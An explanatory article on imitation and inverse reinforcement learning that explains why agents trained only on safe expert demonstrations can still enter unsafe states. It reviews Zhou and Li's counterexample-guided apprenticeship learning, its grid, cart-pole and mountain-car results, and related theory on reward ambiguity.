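# Why learning from safe expert demonstrations can produce unsafe agents

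## Learning from demonstrations, and what the demonstrations leave out

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot arm or the software that steers a car, learns a task from recordings of somebody else doing it. Researchers call whoever does the task the expert, and each recorded run a demonstration. The expert may be a skilled driver, a researcher with a remote control or another computer program. The term does not mean that the expert performs the task well or safely.

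The main reason to learn from demonstrations is to avoid having to write a scoring rule. In reinforcement learning, the alternative, an agent improves by trial and error, and a designer has to specify in numbers how good each outcome is. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving to illustrate the difficulty. A driver keeps a safe following distance, stays off the kerb and well away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could specify how much each of these should count. Demonstrating good driving is much easier, and it is also how people teach a young adult to drive.

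Most of the recordings show runs that went well, and a learner that sees only such runs may get no information about which situations are dangerous. It may also be copying someone whose habits are riskier than the recordings suggest. Either problem can produce an unsafe agent, even when every training example is safe.

### The parts of a driving task

At any moment, a car driving from a house to an office is in some state, meaning everything relevant about its situation, including its position and speed, the traffic nearby, and whether the road is wet. The driver picks an action, such as braking or turning the wheel. The next state depends on the current state, the action, and chance, so the same touch on the brake stops the car on most days but makes it slide on a few. A transition probability is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state.

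A reward is a number that measures how good it is to be in a state (or, in some versions, to take a certain action there). Arriving at the office might be worth 100 points and a collision minus 1,000. Later rewards usually count for less, and the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a reward a hundred steps away counts a little over a third as much as the same reward now. With a factor of 0, only the immediate reward counts, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, and with a factor of 1, all future rewards count equally.

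A policy is the driver's rule for which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take each one. The standard model for this kind of problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. A demonstration is a sequence of states, usually with the actions in between. It contains no rewards, and it records only the one outcome that followed each action, so it doesn't show that the same braking might have caused a slide.

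### Turning demonstrations into a policy

Behaviour cloning, the most direct method, uses supervised learning to fit a policy that gives the expert's actions a high probability in the demonstrated states. This can capture skills that are hard to spell out, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example from the survey *Physical AI* (2026). But the demonstrations show what to do only in states that the expert visited. A crude imitator that Abbeel and Ng used for comparison repeated the expert's action in states where the expert had acted and chose at random everywhere else. A neural network chooses actions more smoothly than this, but it is still extrapolating when it leaves the recorded path. According to *Physical AI*, low imitation error therefore does not guarantee success when the policy runs. Success depends on coverage, the range of states and actions in the training data.

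Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour, then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy for that reward. If a driver slows down near every school, for example, a reward that penalises speed near schools explains this better than one that depends only on travel time. The inferred reward can carry over to situations where plain copying fails. Traffic is different on every trip, so retracing the expert's exact path down the highway would not work, but a reward for keeping a safe distance from other cars still applies. However, many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, a problem central to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* by Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson.

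Abbeel and Ng built an algorithm on this idea and called it apprenticeship learning, a term they also used for learning from an expert in general. The algorithm assumes that somebody has listed the features of a state that could matter, such as whether the car has just hit another car or is in the middle lane, and that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of those features with unknown weights. A policy's feature expectations are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects in a run, on average. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It then finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the set. It repeats these steps until no choice of weights leaves the expert more than slightly ahead. Some mixture of the policies in the set then has nearly the same feature expectations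 as the expert, so it scores nearly as well on the expert's own reward, provided that the reward is a weighted sum of the listed features. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that the algorithm may never recover that reward.

### Unsafe states, risk and negative examples

An unsafe state is one that someone has decided to count as a failure or harm, such as a collision. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) defines unsafe states as those involving damage or injury to the agent or anything else, and reaching one ends the run. Other definitions are looser. In one test problem in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017), a car is in an unsafe state whenever it goes too fast near a mountaintop, even if nothing happens to it.

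The risk of a policy is the probability that a run following it enters an unsafe state within a stated number of steps. This definition follows *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011, first published in 2005), but adds a step limit, which the paper's basic definition did not have. The same policy can have a much higher risk when the limit is longer. If a driver has a one in a thousand chance of a collision at every step, whatever came before, the risk is about 6 per cent over 64 steps and about 63 per cent over 1,000.

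The policy that earns the most reward may not be the least risky. Geibel and Wysotzki treated risk and reward separately, looking for policies that earn a good reward while keeping risk under a limit the user chooses. Risk is a property of a policy, and it is hard to judge from a single run. A driver with a 1 per cent risk of collision per trip has about a 60 per cent chance of completing fifty trips without one.

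A negative example is a state, an action or a whole run that somebody has marked as one to avoid. *MixGAIL* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a paper on autonomous driving, uses the term "negative demonstrations" and gives vehicle collisions as the example, while *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) uses "non-preferred trajectories". Marking a state identifies the hazard, but marking a run leaves open, as Shiarlis and colleagues note, whether the whole run was wrong or only one aspect of it.

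### Why the failures are missing

The most obvious reason demonstrations leave out failures is that failing on purpose can be dangerous. Zhou and Li observe that an expert can often show how a task works but not how it may fail, because a failure such as crashing a vehicle could do irreversible damage.

Experts also routinely avoid danger, since that is part of doing the task well. As a result, according to Lee and colleagues, the recorded states and actions cluster near the best way of doing the task, much of the data is redundant, and hazardous situations rarely appear. More recordings from the same expert will mostly add similar data.

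Zhou and Li say that human experts tend to perform only successful demonstrations. In *Showing versus doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) found in two experiments that people systematically change their behaviour when they demonstrate a task in order to teach it. That result is not about hiding failures, and a thoughtful teacher could also change their behaviour to point out a hazard. But it suggests that demonstrations may be a poor sample of how experts act when they aren't teaching.

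*How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) calls failures unavoidable when people collect robot data by hand, because of operator slips or conditions in the room. Many of these failures never reach the learner. In *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, Grollman and Billard (2012) write that for hard tasks such as helicopter aerobatics or riding a unicycle, experimenters either pay a trained expert or practise until they can do the task themselves, discarding the failed attempts. Shiarlis and colleagues report that some inverse reinforcement learning methods allowed failed runs into the data but treated them as noise to filter out. In *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, a survey of robot datasets, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) find that most datasets remain strongly biased towards success, and that collectors frequently throw away failed and near-failed runs or label them only coarsely.

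There is a technical excuse for leaving out failed runs. Successful and failed runs can give a learner conflicting signals, sometimes in the same state, and both Lee and colleagues and *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* warn that mixing the two carelessly can make training unstable.

Some kinds of failure are scarcer than others. Shiarlis and colleagues argue that failures are often easy to get, because people learning to drive produce plenty of them, failed runs are easy to label, and a beginner can safely demonstrate many kinds of failure in a simulator. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026), a dataset of robot manipulation, contains 85,969 failed runs and 38,385 successful ones across 85 tasks, so failures can outnumber successes when people set out to keep them.

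Failing at a task is different from entering an unsafe state. A gripper can drop a foam block without harming anything, and a driver can arrive early by speeding past a school. The failures that are easy to record tend to be harmless, and Grollman and Billard limited their proposal to attempts that were unsuccessful but "non-catastrophic". The shortage of recorded failures looks like a habit that people can change for tabletop robots, but it is much harder to avoid for cars on real roads.

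### From failed attempts to unsafe agents

Researchers first studied failed demonstrations to teach robots better, and safety became a motive later. In *Donut as I do*, Grollman and Billard (2011) pointed out that work on learning from demonstration assumed the demonstrations were successful and fit to reproduce. They asked what a robot could do if the human had failed, and examined two methods that deliberately avoid repeating the human's mistakes. The donut in the title is a probability distribution with a dip in the middle, so the robot is less likely to do exactly what the human did and more likely to try something close by.

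Their 2012 article explains that a bad example is useful because it gives the robot something to avoid. It also hints at what the person was aiming for, and the spread across several attempts suggests how widely to search. Using this approach, a robot arm stood a foam block on end after seeing only failed attempts, though the method struggled when a task had more quantities to adjust. The stated hope was for better performance, and in *When robots learn from our mistakes*, an account of the work from their university, EPFL, Grollman speaks of robots that learn more quickly and outperform the human.

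In 2016 Shiarlis and colleagues introduced what they believed was the first inverse reinforcement learning algorithm to learn from both successful and failed runs. They included failures because many reward functions can fit the same successes. Some of those functions will also fit the failures, so the learner can rule them out.

In a paper posted in 2017 and presented at a conference on computer-aided verification in 2018, Zhou and Li ask how likely a policy learned through apprenticeship learning is to enter an unsafe state. They give two reasons why that probability might be too high, and illustrate both with a small grid world. The expert's own policy may have a high probability of reaching unsafe states, and a lack of negative examples can leave the learner "unaware of the existence of those unsafe states". Their remedy uses a program to work out how a policy could fail and gives the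 learner those failures as negative examples, so no real crashes are needed.

Both problems can occur even when every demonstration is safe, which makes them easy to confuse. On a mountain road with an unfenced drop on one side, for example, a careful driver stays well away from the edge on every trip, so no recording shows a car near it. An agent trained on these trips may learn to drive along the edge because that route is shorter and nothing in the data counts against it. Without recordings near the edge, a policy trained by behaviour cloning has no example of what to do once the car drifts towards the drop, and a reward inferred by inverse reinforcement learning may rate the edge about the same as any other stretch of road.

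A driver who overtakes on blind bends may have only safe trips on record because nothing happened to be coming. An agent that copied this driver faithfully would take on the same risk, even with a complete map of the road's hazards, and copying more accurately would not make it safer. Besides giving the agent information about hazards, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable and hold the agent to that limit, even where that means departing from the expert. Zhou and Li add that people may set or revise the limit after the agent has finished learning, so an expert who was safe enough when recorded can become an unsafe model to copy.

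## Small experiments in which safe demonstrations produced unsafe agents

Zhou and Li tested Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning algorithm in three simulated worlds, each small enough for a program to calculate a policy's risk. In each world, they gave the algorithm thousands of demonstrations, none of which entered an unsafe state. The resulting policies still had a risk of 82.6 per cent on a grid, 49.1 per cent for balancing a pole and 69.2 per cent for driving a car out of a valley.

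### The grid

An agent starts in the upper-left corner of the eight-by-eight grid and has to reach the lower-right corner. At each step it can stay put or move to an adjacent cell, but there is a 20 per cent chance that it moves at random instead. Passing beside an unsafe cell is therefore risky even if the agent never chooses to enter it.

Every cell has a reward, and the unsafe cells have low ones. The expert is a program that follows the best policy for these rewards. The low rewards give it a reason to avoid unsafe cells, but it can still enter them, and Zhou and Li calculated a 24.6 per cent chance that it does so within 64 steps.

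The apprentice gets recorded runs and four features for each cell instead of the rewards. Each feature is a radial basis function, a number that depends only on the distance to one reference cell. The reference cells are the two with the highest rewards and the two with the lowest. These features help a fair amount, because two of them are already centered on the worst cells in the grid, and the algorithm only has to work out which features should have a negative weight.

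Zhou and Li then supplied 10,000 expert runs, all of which reached the goal without passing through an unsafe cell. These runs were almost certainly selected, because an expert with this risk would normally fail in about a quarter of its runs. Apprenticeship learning from these runs produced a policy with a risk of 82.6 per cent, more than three times the expert's.

The algorithm inferred a reward map with high rewards in the goal area, but it assigned the unsafe cells about the same reward as the cells around them. Avoiding the unsafe regions therefore earns no extra reward, and in the example that Zhou and Li plot, the best policy for this map goes through them.

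A perfect copy of the expert would have had a risk of 24.6 per cent on the grid. The other 58 percentage points of the apprentice's risk came from behaving differently from the expert, which the algorithm allows because it compares feature totals rather than routes.

### Cart-pole and mountain-car

The other two tasks come from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated problems for testing reinforcement learning. In cart-pole, a pole stands on a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right at each step to keep the pole from falling. A run lasts at most 200 steps. The agent breaks the safety rule if the pole leans 20 degrees or more to one side while the cart is at least 0.3 units from the centre on that side. If the pole falls near the centre, the agent fails at the task but doesn't break the rule.

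Zhou and Li used 2,000 demonstrations that kept the pole up for all 200 steps and never broke the safety rule. The apprentice kept the pole up for 165 steps on average, so it had learned much of the skill, but its risk of breaking the rule was 49.1 per cent.

In mountain-car, an underpowered car has to get from the bottom of a valley to the top of the hill on the right. It can't drive straight up, so it has to roll back and forth to build momentum. A run fails if the car hasn't reached the top after 66 steps. For safety, the car must stay below a speed of 0.04 within 0.1 units of either end of the track, in case there is a cliff beyond it. All 2,000 demonstrations reached the top without breaking this speed limit, in 40 steps on average.

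The apprentice took 54 steps and had a 69.2 per cent risk of speeding. Zhou and Li observed that it accelerated all the way up the left-hand hill, which gives the car the most energy for the climb on the right. This is a sensible way to do the task if you don't know about the speed limit.

The mountain-car result is weaker evidence than the cart-pole one because apprenticeship learning did not converge on mountain-car. After 50 rounds it still had no policy whose feature expectations were close enough to the expert's. Some of the 69.2 per cent may therefore reflect poor imitation, and a better imitator might have driven more safely. On cart-pole the algorithm stopped after two rounds, so that apprentice passed the algorithm's test of similarity but was still unsafe. The test was not very strict, though, because it allowed a distance of 10 between the two sets of feature expectations, when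 the discounted total of any one feature can be at most 100.

Zhou and Li don't report the expert's own risk on either task, so we can't separate inherited risk from new risk the way we can on the grid.

### Counterexample-guided apprenticeship learning

As a remedy, Zhou and Li propose an algorithm called counterexample-guided apprenticeship learning. Besides the demonstrations, it needs a model of the environment and a safety rule with a numerical limit, such as "the chance of entering an unsafe state within 64 steps must be at most 20 per cent". They write these rules in probabilistic computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about probability.

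A program called a probabilistic model checker then works out whether a policy obeys the rule. Once the policy is fixed, the model gives the probability of moving from each state to every other state in one step. The calculation can run backwards from the end. With no steps left, the risk is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 everywhere else. With one step left, the risk in a safe state is the chance of moving straight into an unsafe one. With two steps left, it is the average of the one-step risks of the possible next states, weighted by how likely each is. After 64 such rounds, the number at the starting cell is the policy's risk. It takes every possible run into account, including very unlikely ones.

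The full algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a policy that already obeys the rule, however useless it is, and put it in a set of safe policies.
2. Run ordinary apprenticeship learning on the demonstrations to get a first candidate.
3. Use the model checker to calculate the candidate's risk.
4. If the risk is too high, list runs in which this candidate would enter an unsafe state, taking the most probable first, until their combined probability exceeds the limit. This list is a counterexample, and it serves as a negative example.
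5. If the risk is within the limit, add the candidate to the set of safe policies. Stop if it is also close enough to the expert.
6. Otherwise, choose new reward weights using the expert's runs, the safe policies and the counterexamples. Compute the best policy for those weights and go back to step 3.

The counterexample needs only some of the failing runs, enough for their combined probability to exceed the limit. If the limit is 20 per cent and the candidate's risk is 82.6 per cent, failing runs with a combined probability of just over 20 per cent are enough.

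Most of the work happens in step 6. The learner looks for the feature weights w that make this quantity as large as possible:

k × w·(E − P) + (1 − k) × w·(Q − C)

Here E is the expert's feature expectations, and multiplying feature expectations by w gives a score. P, Q and C are the feature expectations of the highest-scoring safe policy, the lowest-scoring safe policy and the highest-scoring counterexample, respectively. The first term measures how far the expert outscores the best safe policy, as in ordinary apprenticeship learning. The second measures how far even the worst safe policy outscores the failures. A reward with these weights should therefore favour what the expert does and penalise what happens in failing runs.

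The number k, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between imitation and avoidance. The algorithm starts at k = 1, where the counterexamples have no effect and the method is ordinary apprenticeship learning. Each time a candidate fails the safety check, k moves halfway towards a lower bound, initially 0, which gives more weight to avoiding failures. When a candidate passes, its value of k becomes the new lower bound, and the search restarts from k = 1 for a policy closer to the expert. If k gets within 0.00001 of the lower bound and the candidates are still unsafe, the algorithm stops and returns the safe policy closest to the expert. In the experiments, the search also ended after 50 rounds.

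Zhou and Li prove (Theorem 1) that if the starting policy obeys the safety rule, the final policy does too, and its feature expectations are at least as close to the expert's as those of the starting policy. This is because the algorithm can only return a policy that has passed the check, and it picks the closest one it has found.

The theorem does not guarantee that the final policy will be useful. In the worst case the algorithm returns the policy it started with, which on the grid could be an agent that never leaves its first cell. Zhou and Li point out that there may be no better policy to find, since one that both obeys the rule and resembles the expert may not exist. The theorem also requires a safe policy before learning begins. This is easy to supply on the grid, where standing still is safe, but harder for a car on a motorway, where standing still is dangerous.

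### What the safety limits cost

On the grid, a risk limit of 20 per cent produced a policy with a risk of 19.0 per cent, and a limit of 5 per cent produced one with a risk of 4.2 per cent. Both are safer than the expert. The unsafe regions have clearly low rewards in the new reward map, even though the learner used the same four features as before. The features could therefore represent the hazard, but ordinary apprenticeship learning had not produced the right weights from successful runs. Zhou and Li don't report how well these safer policies did at reaching the goal, so it is unknown whether the limits made them worse at it.

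They do report it for the other two tasks. More steps are better in cart-pole, because the pole stays up longer, but worse in mountain-car, because the car takes longer to reach the top.

| Risk limit | Cart-pole: risk | Cart-pole: average steps | Mountain-car: risk | Mountain-car: average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary apprenticeship learning) | 49.1% | 165 | 69.2% | 54 |
| 60% | not tested | not tested | 43.4% | 57 |
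| 50% | not tested | not tested | 47.2% | 55 |
| 40% | not tested | not tested | 29.3% | 61 |
| 30% | 17.2% | 121 | 18.9% | 64 |
| 25% | 9.3% | 136 | not tested | not tested |
| 20% | 17.2% | 122 | 4.9% | never reached the top |
| 15% | 6.9% | 118 | not tested | not tested |
| 10% | 7.2% | 136 | not tested | not tested |
| 5% | 0.04% | 83 | not tested | not tested |
| Safest possible policy | 0.0% | 8 | 0.0% | never reached the top |

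Every policy stayed within its limit, as the theorem guarantees. Zhou and Li describe cart-pole performance at limits from 30 to 10 per cent as comparable to that of ordinary apprenticeship learning, which is a little generous, since the pole stayed up for 118 to 136 steps, compared with 165 under ordinary apprenticeship learning. At a limit of 5 per cent, performance fell by half. The safest policy lets the pole drop immediately, before the cart has moved far enough to break the rule.

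Mountain-car has much less room for compromise. Even at a limit of 30 per cent, which few people would accept for a real car, the average run took 64 of the 66 steps allowed. At 20 per cent the car never reached the top. The demonstrations show that a driver can get there in 40 steps without speeding, at least some of the time, so the task and the speed limit look compatible. The algorithm may have failed to find a policy that satisfies both.

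### Experts who really are safe

One objection to the grid experiment is that the expert was dangerous to begin with. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in a similar experiment, reported in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. They randomly generated 10 by 10 grids, each with 20 goal cells and 10 "limited" cells that the agent could visit only so often. Every demonstration came from a policy that kept within those limits. They repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds, whereas the 82.6 per cent figure comes from a single grid.

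Lindner and colleagues tried three ways of using inverse reinforcement learning to find a policy for a new reward:

- infer a reward from each demonstrator, average them, and add the result to the new reward
- split the inferred rewards into a part specific to each demonstrator and a penalty that all of them share
- tell the learner each demonstrator's true reward, so that it only has to infer the shared penalty

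None of the three learned safe policies. They came closest when the test used the same grid and the same kinds of goal as the demonstrations, but they still often broke the limits. The main results used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Maximum margin inverse reinforcement learning, which is more similar to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, gave similar results.

This supports the view that safe demonstrations from a safe expert can still lead to an unsafe agent, but it isn't a direct replication. The limits apply to the expected number of visits, with later visits counting for less, and not to the chance of ever entering a forbidden cell. The learners also had to combine what they inferred with a new reward, which is harder than repeating the original task. Lindner and colleagues say that no established method existed for their problem, so they had to adapt these methods for the comparison.

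Their results also show that the demonstrations did not cause the unsafe behaviour. Their own method, which infers limits instead of rewards, stayed safe using the same data. So did an idealised form of imitation that stored the demonstrators' actual policies and picked the one that best suited the new reward. The imitation became unsafe only when the environment changed. The demonstrators had acted in a grid with a 20 per cent chance of random moves, and the test grid had none, so the same policies led to different numbers of visits.

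### Whether the counterexamples do the work

Zhou and Li attribute the apprentice's risk partly to the lack of negative examples. The risk fell when they supplied counterexamples, but that doesn't quite prove their explanation, because the model checker rejects every policy that breaks the limit. The final policy would be safe even if the counterexamples taught the learner nothing. A cleaner test would run the same search with and without the counterexamples and compare how quickly each run finds a good safe policy.

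In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) made that kind of comparison, but with reinforcement learning instead of imitation. They trained decision-tree policies on cart-pole and a version of mountain-car. A verifier then tracked every state that a policy could reach from any permitted start. When it found a failure, it traced the steps back to an earlier point, and half of the next round of training runs began there. The control condition differed only in that all training runs began from the usual starting states.

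The counterexamples helped, but the control condition without them did well too. On cart-pole, the verifier could initially prove the policies safe for 63.8 steps on average. This rose to at least 92.7 steps with counterexamples and at least 85.2 without. The version with counterexamples got as far in two rounds as the control did in ten. On mountain-car, where "unsafe" meant failing to reach the goal within 200 steps, 53 of 60 runs with counterexamples ended with a fully proven policy, compared with 46 of 60 without. Performance on cart-pole again suffered, with the average return falling from 496 to 423 with counterexamples and to 477 without.

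König and colleagues also show why it helps to calculate risk instead of estimating it from test runs. One of the decision trees they checked, which another method had extracted from an existing policy, earned close to the maximum return on cart-pole. It broke the safety rule from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 runs would almost certainly have missed these failures. However, their verifier needs an exact model of the environment and often ran out of memory. It could not prove any cart-pole policy safe for all 200 steps.

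### Small worlds, approximate models and hand-written rules

The grid has only 64 states, and its transition probabilities are known exactly. Cart-pole and mountain-car have continuous positions and speeds, and Zhou and Li treated the dynamics of both as unknown. They built a simplified model of each from sampled data and ran the model checker on it. The 49.1 per cent risk on cart-pole was therefore calculated from the simplified model, while the average of 165 steps comes from 5,000 runs in the simulator. If the model is inaccurate, the true risk could be higher or lower, and a policy that satisfies Theorem 1 in the model could exceed the limit in practice.

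The experiments also use few features, all chosen by hand. Cart-pole has 30 and mountain-car has 20, and nearly all of them are distances to sampled states. A richer set might have helped the apprentice distinguish safe from unsafe behaviour, or it might have given the apprentice more ways to go wrong. The experiments don't vary the features, so they don't show whether either would happen. They also don't vary the number of demonstrations or include runs in which the expert fails.

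Checking time grows quickly with the size of the world. One round of the algorithm takes about a second and a half on the 8 by 8 grid and nearly a minute on a 64 by 64 grid. *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhao, 2022), a master's project, extended the method to two agents that share a grid, so the number of joint states is the square of the number of cells. One round on a 16 by 16 grid took about an hour and three quarters.

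Zhao's project is also the closest thing to a replication. On an 8 by 8 grid, the two agents had risks of 92 and 87 per cent after apprenticeship learning without the safety check. With the check and a limit of 25 per cent, the risks fell to 34 and 26 per cent. Both are still above the limit, which should be impossible if the guarantee carries over to two agents, as Zhao says it does. Zhao doesn't explain the discrepancy. These percentages also can't be compared with the original ones, because Zhao measured risk over 4,096 joint steps and changed how the random moves work.

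Somebody also has to write the safety rule. In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which states were unsafe and could specify them for the model checker. This is fine for a speed limit, but where nobody has a full list of hazards, it assumes that the hardest part of the problem is already solved. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, identify the counterexample-guided method as the closest earlier work to their own, but criticise its rule language for not covering continuous spaces or timed intervals. They use a logic that handles both, and score each demonstration by how well it satisfies the rules. Their logic can express more kinds of rule, but people still have to come up with the rules.

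In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020), Zhou, Gao and colleagues, again including Li, worked on continuous tasks. They paired a learned policy with a safety controller that looks a few steps ahead and takes over if the policy is about to do something unsafe, then used the corrected runs as new training data. In a version of mountain-car with a speed limit at the top, the original policy, trained by reinforcement learning, took 83.8 steps on average and broke the limit in every run they plotted. Training directly on the controller's corrections gave a policy that took 89.3 steps. A more careful method, which looked for safe runs as similar as possible to the original ones, took 84.9 steps and never broke the limit in testing. This was only about one step slower than the original policy, so the steep losses in the 2018 experiments may be due more to that algorithm than to the task.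 The new training runs were all safe too, but they came from the places where the policy had been about to go wrong.

Some evidence suggests that the same problem occurs in larger control tasks. *RAIL* (Santara, 2017) examined generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy until a classifier can't tell its runs from the expert's. On several standard benchmarks, the imitator was often more likely than the expert to have runs that scored very badly, and adding a penalty for the worst runs reduced the difference. A bad score is only a stand-in for danger, since these benchmarks had no list of unsafe states.

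## Why recovering the reward does not secure safety

On Zhou and Li's grid, the apprentice entered unsafe cells because the reward it inferred was about the same there as in the surrounding cells. Trying to infer the reward more accurately does not guarantee safety, because demonstrations rarely determine the reward, and even an agent with exactly the right reward can take unacceptable risks.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

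Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. Label the expert's action in each state as action 1. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of every state, γ is the discount factor, I is the identity matrix, and P₁ and Pₐ are tables of the transition probabilities for action 1 and action a. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state if the agent keeps acting as the expert does. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the expected value of the next state is at least as high under the expert's action as under any other action.

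A reward of zero everywhere fits any expert's demonstrations, because every state then has a value of zero. Jordan Alexander points out in *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer in The Gradient, that all policies are optimal for that reward. A driver who brakes for pedestrians is therefore acting optimally for a reward that does not penalize hitting them. Ng and Russell use the term "degeneracy" for the fact that many rewards fit the same behavior.

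Many reward functions can explain the same expert behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere. "Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" adds two preferences to choose among them. It favours rewards that make the expert's action much better than the next best one, which counts against the all-zero reward. It also favours rewards of small magnitude, which tends to leave most states at exactly zero. Both preferences are reasonable, but neither concerns safety. If a reward for reaching the goal already explains the expert's route, adding a penalty for a cliff increases the total magnitude of the rewards, so a method with a strong enough preference for small magnitudes will leave the cliff at zero.

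### What demonstrations can settle

More data doesn't remove the problem, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021). To get further, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch assume that the expert is slightly random, as much of the later theory does. In their model, the expert takes each action with a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's long-run value. The expert therefore takes better actions more often, but every action has some chance. The frequencies then show how much the actions differ in value. If the expert takes one action a tenth as often as another, its long-run value is about 2.3 points lower.

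Kang (2026) shows in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that the expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to a "potential", an arbitrary number attached to each state. Changing the potentials moves reward from a state to the actions that lead to it, without changing what the expert would do.

Suppose a crash carries a penalty of 1,000 points, and taking a certain bend fast on a dry road has a 1 per cent chance of causing one, while taking it slowly has none. A substitute reward that subtracts 10 points for taking the bend fast, and nothing for a crash, produces the same behaviour if we ignore discounting. Then the road ices over, and even slow driving has a 5 per cent chance of a crash. Taking the bend slowly now has an expected penalty of 50 points, so a detour with a penalty of 20 would be better. Under the substitute reward, taking the bend slowly still has no penalty,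 so the agent has no reason to take the detour.

*Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) argues that demonstrations can rank the actions within a state but don't show how good one state is compared with another. Safety often depends on that comparison between states.

Demonstrations in a second environment can help identify the true reward. Recordings of the same driver on ice would distinguish the two rewards above, because only the true one explains a detour. Cao and colleagues show that sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity, and so can demonstrations from experts who share a reward but discount the future differently. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a simulator can easily vary the road conditions, but every new demonstration needs a skilled human operator.

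These results also assume that the learner knows exactly how often the expert takes each action. That is hard to estimate for hazardous actions, and the worse the hazard, the harder it is, because the expert takes the action less often. In the slightly random model, with two actions to choose from, an expert takes an action that is worse by 10 points about once in 22,000 decisions, and one that is worse by 20 points about once in 485 million. A few thousand recordings would probably contain no example of either, so the learner couldn't distinguish a penalty of 20 from one of 200.

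Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. However, their error measure gives little importance to combinations of weights that the demonstrations barely constrain, so the weight on a rare hazard could be badly wrong while the measured error is small.

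### States the expert never visits

The reward is most ambiguous in states that the expert never enters. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, prove that a reward is compatible with the expert as long as leaving the expert's path would not increase the total reward, regardless of which actions would be best after leaving it.

Recordings of a careful driver who avoids a cliff edge limit how high the reward for driving along it can be, because the driver would have gone there if it were worthwhile. But they don't show how low the reward is, since they would look the same whether driving along the edge would delay the driver by a few seconds or destroy the car.

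Lazzati and colleagues argue that behaviour off the expert's path is irrelevant, because an agent that takes the expert's actions never leaves that path. This is true for an agent that reproduces those actions exactly, in the same environment and from the same starting points.

Even working out the ceiling takes information that recordings of the expert don't contain. To check whether departing from the expert's behavior would earn more reward, the learner has to know where the departure leads, and the recordings show only the results of the expert's actions. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no amount of data is enough to learn the full set of rewards compatible with the expert's behavior if the data covers only some states and actions.

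Lazzati and colleagues also prove a more specific result, under the heading "A Bitter Lesson". Suppose the learner has only the expert's recordings, and the expert always does the same thing in the same state. Then the learner can be sure a reward is compatible only if it gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as every alternative. The ordinary explanation for braking, that it loses time now but prevents a crash later, doesn't meet this condition. That explanation may well be right, but the learner can't confirm it without knowing what happens to drivers who don't brake. Lazzati and colleagues say this makes inverse reinforcement learning closer to behaviour cloning, with the same limitations. Data from a more exploratory policy would solve the problem, but exploring near a real cliff is dangerous.

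Another option is to fill the gap with an assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires every action that no demonstrator took to be worse than the best available action by at least a set margin. This is a sensible default near cliffs, but the researcher chooses the margin rather than learning it from the data, and the same margin applies to pulling into an empty lay-by that nobody happened to use.

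### What apprenticeship learning guarantees

Abbeel and Ng get around the ambiguity with a guarantee that doesn't depend on finding the true reward. Written out, the step that chooses the feature weights w makes the expert's margin t as large as possible, subject to

w·E ≥ w·Pⱼ + t for every earlier policy j, with ‖w‖ ≤ 1

E denotes the expert's feature expectations, and Pⱼ denotes those of policy j. The length of the weight vector w, written ‖w‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Without a limit on ‖w‖, the algorithm could increase the margin just by scaling up the weights.

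Once the largest possible t is no bigger than a tolerance ε, some mixture of the policies has feature expectations L within a distance ε of E. To run the mixture, the agent picks one of the policies at random at the start and follows it for the whole run. Suppose the expert's true reward is w*·f(s), where f(s) lists the features of state s and w* has a length of at most 1. The difference between the apprentice's expected score and the expert's is then

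|w*·L − w*·E| ≤ ‖w*‖ × ‖L − E‖ ≤ ε

This holds for every such w*, so the algorithm never has to work out which one is correct.

The same argument gives a safety bound. Let u(s) be 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, and suppose there are weights w, of any length, for which u(s) = w·f(s) in every state. Then w·E is the expected discounted number of steps the expert spends in unsafe states, and w·L is the same quantity for the apprentice. They differ by at most ‖w‖ε. The apprentice must therefore be nearly as safe as the expert if the expert is safe, the features capture the hazard, and the match is close.

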